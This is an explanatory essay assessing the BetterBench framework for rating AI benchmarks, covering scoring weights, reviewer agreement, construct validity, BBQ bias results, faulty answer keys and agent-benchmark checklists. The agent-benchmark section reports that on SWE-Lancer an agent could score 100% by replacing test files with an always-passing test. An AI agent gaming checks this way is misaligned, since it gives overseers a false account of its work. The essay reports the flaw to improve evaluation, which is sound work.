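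Reuel and colleagues compared the FM and non-FM groups using bootstrap resampling, which draws many new samples at random from the existing scores, with repeats allowed, to see how much the difference between the group means varies. They found no significant difference in design or usability at the 95% confidence level, but with 16 benchmarks in one group and 8 in the other, the test could have detected only a large difference. They report no such test for the separate stages, so the two-point gap in implementation may be due to chance.

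According to the BetterBench website, there are statistically significant quality differences "within and across both categories". The paper's results contradict this if "across" means between FM and non-FM benchmarks, and the paper reports no significance test for differences within each category. The evidence for differences in quality is the wide spread of scores in the paper, such as the gap between MMLU and GPQA.

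## What a BetterBench score can and cannot support

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. Some only make a score less precise, which users can allow for. The most important is that the framework doesn't test construct validity.

### Weights, reviewers and access to experts

BetterBench gives every criterion the same weight, regardless of how hard it is to meet or how much it helps users. A team that spends an afternoon adding a contact address, a licence and a requirements file can gain up to 45 points, three times as many as a team that spends a week writing a replication script. Reuel and colleagues concede that developers could game the assessment by concentrating on the easy criteria, but reply that a benchmark that meets only those is still better than one that meets none. This is true, though users usually have to choose between benchmarks that each meet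 some criteria.

The reviewers are another source of error. They agreed on every final score, but the main text of the paper doesn't say how often they agreed before discussing their scores. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, did publish such a figure for their own review of language-model benchmarks. Two people independently coded 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On a four-step scale like BetterBench's, that corresponds to identical scores on

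$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.524 \approx 64\%$$

of the criteria, or different scores on about 16 of the 46. If BetterBench's reviewers did equally well, and each disagreement was a single step in a random direction, their overall averages would typically differ by about 0.4 points. If one reviewer was always the stricter, the difference would be about 1.8 points. Discussion probably removed some of this error. Still, a one-point gap between two benchmarks is weak evidence, whereas the gap of 5.5 points between MMLU and GPQA is too large to explain in this way.

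Reuel and colleagues also concede that criteria such as the involvement of domain experts favour teams with money and connections, and that strict standards could discourage researchers at other institutions from building benchmarks. A team that neither includes nor consults an expert loses up to 15 points on one of 14 design criteria, which lowers its design score by up to about 1.1. That may be unfair to a team that couldn't afford an expert, but someone choosing a medical benchmark still needs to know whether a clinician checked the questions.

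### Describing a link without testing it

Two design criteria come close to assessing construct validity. To meet them, developers must define the ability they want to test and describe how each task relates to it, but the reviewer doesn't judge whether the description is right.

Reuel and colleagues leave that judgement to experts in each field. Bean and colleagues examined the subject in more depth, with 29 expert reviewers and a much larger sample. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024 and used keywords to narrow these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out articles that didn't introduce a suitable benchmark, leaving 522. The reviewers read those and kept 445. For each one, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about the phenomenon the benchmark was supposed to measure, the tasks, the metric and the developers' claims.

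Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Researchers disagree, for example, about what "harmlessness" means. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% used only test items that happened to be easy to obtain. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In 53.4% of the articles, the developers offered some evidence of construct validity.

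Even that last figure is generous. Bean and colleagues counted cases in which developers merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Like BetterBench, the review mostly records what developers wrote, and a developer can argue well for a test that turns out to be invalid. But its eight recommendations do cover several things that BetterBench leaves out:

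| Recommendation | Closest BetterBench criteria | What BetterBench leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Tested capability | Measuring its components separately |
| Measure only that phenomenon | Automatic evaluation, in part | Controlling for unrelated skills, such as following a required format |
| Build a representative dataset | Representativeness; input sensitivity | Verifying the quality of every item |
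| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Data sources; related benchmarks | Comparing results on the old and new versions |
| Prepare for contamination | Unique identifier or encryption; "training on test set" task | Holding back some items for later tests |
| Compare models statistically | Statistical significance | Justifying the sample size |
| Analyse errors | None | Checking whether models fail for the expected reasons |
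| Justify construct validity | Link from capability to task; real-world value; limitations | Little, since both ask for an argument |

Bean and colleagues try out their recommendations on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but less clearly valid for measuring "logical reasoning". Its developers attribute the problems' difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the problems also require arithmetic. A model that gets the problem about the baker's rolls wrong may have misread the question or miscalculated 6 × 12. Bean and colleagues would rate how much each problem depends on each skill and analyse the models' mistakes, neither of which a BetterBench assessor looks for.

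### What BBQ measures

Developers use BBQ, one of the 24 benchmarks that BetterBench assessed, to test language models for social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to pick who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be reproducing a stereotype about men, or it may just be bad at detecting when information is missing.

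Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how benchmarks rank the same models. The researchers, from Michigan, Stanford and other institutions, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure. A good bias test should rank models much as other bias tests do, and less as reasoning tests do. To check this for BBQ's accuracy score, they calculated

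$$\overline{|\rho|}_{\text{reasoning}} - \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{bias}} = 0.15$$

where each term is the average strength of the correlation, ignoring its sign, between BBQ's ranking of the models and the rankings from the reasoning or other bias benchmarks. A positive result means that BBQ accuracy is closer to reasoning. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.23, and the result was also positive when Desai and colleagues analysed older and newer models separately.

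The same method gave a similar result for the fairness part of DecodingTrust, another of BetterBench's 24 benchmarks. The model is given details such as a person's age, education, race and gender, and predicts whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The metric compares these predictions across groups. The model rankings correlated more strongly with rankings from knowledge benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks, but the correlation with knowledge was negative, so models that did well on knowledge tended to do worse on fairness. This may be because models that know more about real inequalities make predictions that differ more between groups, and so score worse.

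This is good evidence that BBQ accuracy alone is a poor measure of bias, but weaker evidence that it measures reasoning. Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of general ability, which tends to raise scores on many benchmarks. In their data, a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark ranked models about as similarly as two benchmarks of the same kind did, so BBQ's link to reasoning may reflect little more than general ability. The bias benchmarks also agreed only weakly with each other. Desai and colleagues point out that this doesn't necessarily mean the benchmarks are badly made, since bias may be several different things. The test didn't examine BBQ's separate bias score.

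The finding still matters to anyone reading a model announcement. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark score reported when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were released. If BBQ accuracy mainly reflects ability, a more capable model will look less biased whether or not it is. None of BetterBench's 46 criteria would lower BBQ's BetterBench score because of this. Benchmark developers can, however, run a similar check at fairly low cost by testing some of the same models on a new benchmark and comparing the results with the scores Desai and colleagues released.

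### Wrong answer keys and broken agent tests

A benchmark can have a sound concept and still contain bad questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which Reuel co-authored, describes a way to find them without reading every item. The method starts from a table showing which models answered which questions correctly. Models that do well on the rest of a benchmark should be more likely to answer any given question correctly. If weaker models get it right and stronger ones get it wrong, the question or its answer key may be faulty.

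Researchers flagged the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, several of them subject areas of MMLU, and had people with relevant knowledge check them. In the benchmark with the highest hit rate, 42 of the 50 were flawed. This 84% applies only to the flagged questions and doesn't measure how common errors are overall. One MMLU answer key wrongly stated that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, when it rises. On one GSM8K problem, the grading software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Grading errors like this come from the software that runs the test, so a different evaluation program may not have them.

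A few faulty questions can considerably change a ranking when the leading models make few other mistakes. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier revision of GSM8K, after which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place among the models compared. In BetterBench, a wrong answer in a benchmark's answer key lowers the benchmark's score only indirectly, for example if a user reports the error on GitHub and nobody addresses it within three months.

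Benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using software tools, can go wrong in more ways. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) offer a separate checklist for them in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. It covers task validity, meaning that an agent can complete a task only if it has the intended ability, and outcome validity, meaning that passing the automatic check shows the agent completed the task. They applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks, none among BetterBench's 24. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting.

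The airline section of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, includes impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct response is to leave the booking alone, so an agent that does nothing passes these tasks. Such an agent scored 38%, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%. On SWE-Lancer, a software-engineering benchmark, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work by replacing the test files with a test that always passes.

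BetterBench might have caught the first problem. One of its criteria covers what random guessing would score, and a team that included a do-nothing agent in that baseline would have noticed its 38% score. None of the 46 criteria would lead a reviewer to the second problem, because none covers whether an agent can reach the test files. The yearly code check can also miss broken tasks. In OSWorld, which tests how well agents operate a computer, 13 of 46 browser tasks stopped working because outside websites had changed, and a successful build of the benchmark's own code wouldn't necessarily reveal that. The checklist from Zhu and colleagues is therefore worth using alongside BetterBench when assessing an agent benchmark.

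### Saturated benchmarks keep their scores

BetterBench has no criteria for retirement because assessors can't judge how a benchmark is retired while it is still active. But several of the 24 benchmarks it scored are now at least partly saturated. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA because leading models score too close together. Truong and colleagues describe GSM8K and MMLU's high-school maths questions as saturated. Desai and colleagues excluded the stereotype part of DecodingTrust because the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the score range. Saturation doesn't affect a BetterBench score, so a benchmark can score well for design and usability even if it is no longer useful for ranking current models.

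The maintenance rules may reward developers for not retiring a benchmark. If a team archives its code, as Reuel and colleagues advise, its score on the yearly check would fall to 0 after a year, unless the reviewers marked that criterion n/a. A team that kept testing the code of a saturated benchmark would still get 15.

Old benchmarks stay in use. Desai and colleagues examined 11 major model releases between April 2025 and March 2026 and found that seven included results on MMLU. Before using a BetterBench score to choose a benchmark, it's worth checking whether recent results on that benchmark still separate the models in question.

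### Choosing, improving and regulating

The framework works best for developers who want to improve their own benchmark. They don't need to trust the weights or the average, because each missing item is a concrete task, such as releasing a script or documenting how annotators worked. The main danger is that developers will stop once they have met the criteria, without checking the answer key, analysing the models' errors or comparing results with those of related benchmarks.

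A BetterBench score can also help a user choose between two similar benchmarks, provided that both plausibly measure what the user cares about. If two sets of medical questions cover the same specialties, the one with working code, documented annotation and reported uncertainty is the better choice. The score can't help much with a choice between a medical exam and a set of simulated consultations, because the user first has to decide which is closer to the intended job. For similar benchmarks, a large difference on the criteria that matter to the user is more informative than a small difference in the average.

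Regulators need to be more cautious with BetterBench scores. Reuel and colleagues suggest that a regulator could accept only benchmarks above a certain score as proof of compliance, but they also warn that their assessment provides only minimum quality assurance and can't show whether a benchmark suits a particular purpose. These positions are compatible only if the regulator treats the minimum score as an entry requirement and examines suitability separately. Suppose a rule required evidence that a hiring assistant isn't biased. If BBQ met the minimum score, a developer could submit a high BBQ accuracy, which might show that the model is capable rather than unbiased.

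A fixed minimum score would also strengthen the incentive to collect easy points, and because the score is an average, a benchmark could pass without reporting any uncertainty. A regulator would do better to require specific items, such as accessible test data, working evaluation code and error margins, along with an independent review of validity for the use in question. Reuel and colleagues suggest mandatory reporting as one way to stop model developers from choosing which results to publish, and that doesn't require a minimum score.

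BetterBench covers only public benchmarks, which excludes some official tests. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a programme that grades models on exclusive data, as Kelley (2026) reported in July in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Keeping test data private helps against contamination.

### Evidence of uptake

There is little documented evidence that people outside the project use BetterBench to make decisions. AutoTune, the traffic-simulation benchmark, is the clearest example of a later benchmark with a completed checklist. Researchers do cite the framework. Bean and colleagues, for instance, credit it with bringing together best practices for a benchmark's whole lifecycle, but add that concrete practices that ensure construct validity remain difficult to identify. The Digital Government Hub, an online resource library, lists the policy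 brief by Reuel and colleagues. The listing shows that the brief has reached people who work on government technology, but it isn't evidence that any agency has adopted the brief.

Official guidance now covers some of the same topics as BetterBench. In January 2026 NIST published a draft of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, aimed mainly at technical staff who evaluate AI systems. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, doesn't mention BetterBench. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, published guidance that doesn't cover how to build new evaluations or interpret results, so benchmark developers would still need something like the BetterBench checklist.

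The project's own growth is hard to confirm. The BetterBench home page still refers to the original 24 assessments.
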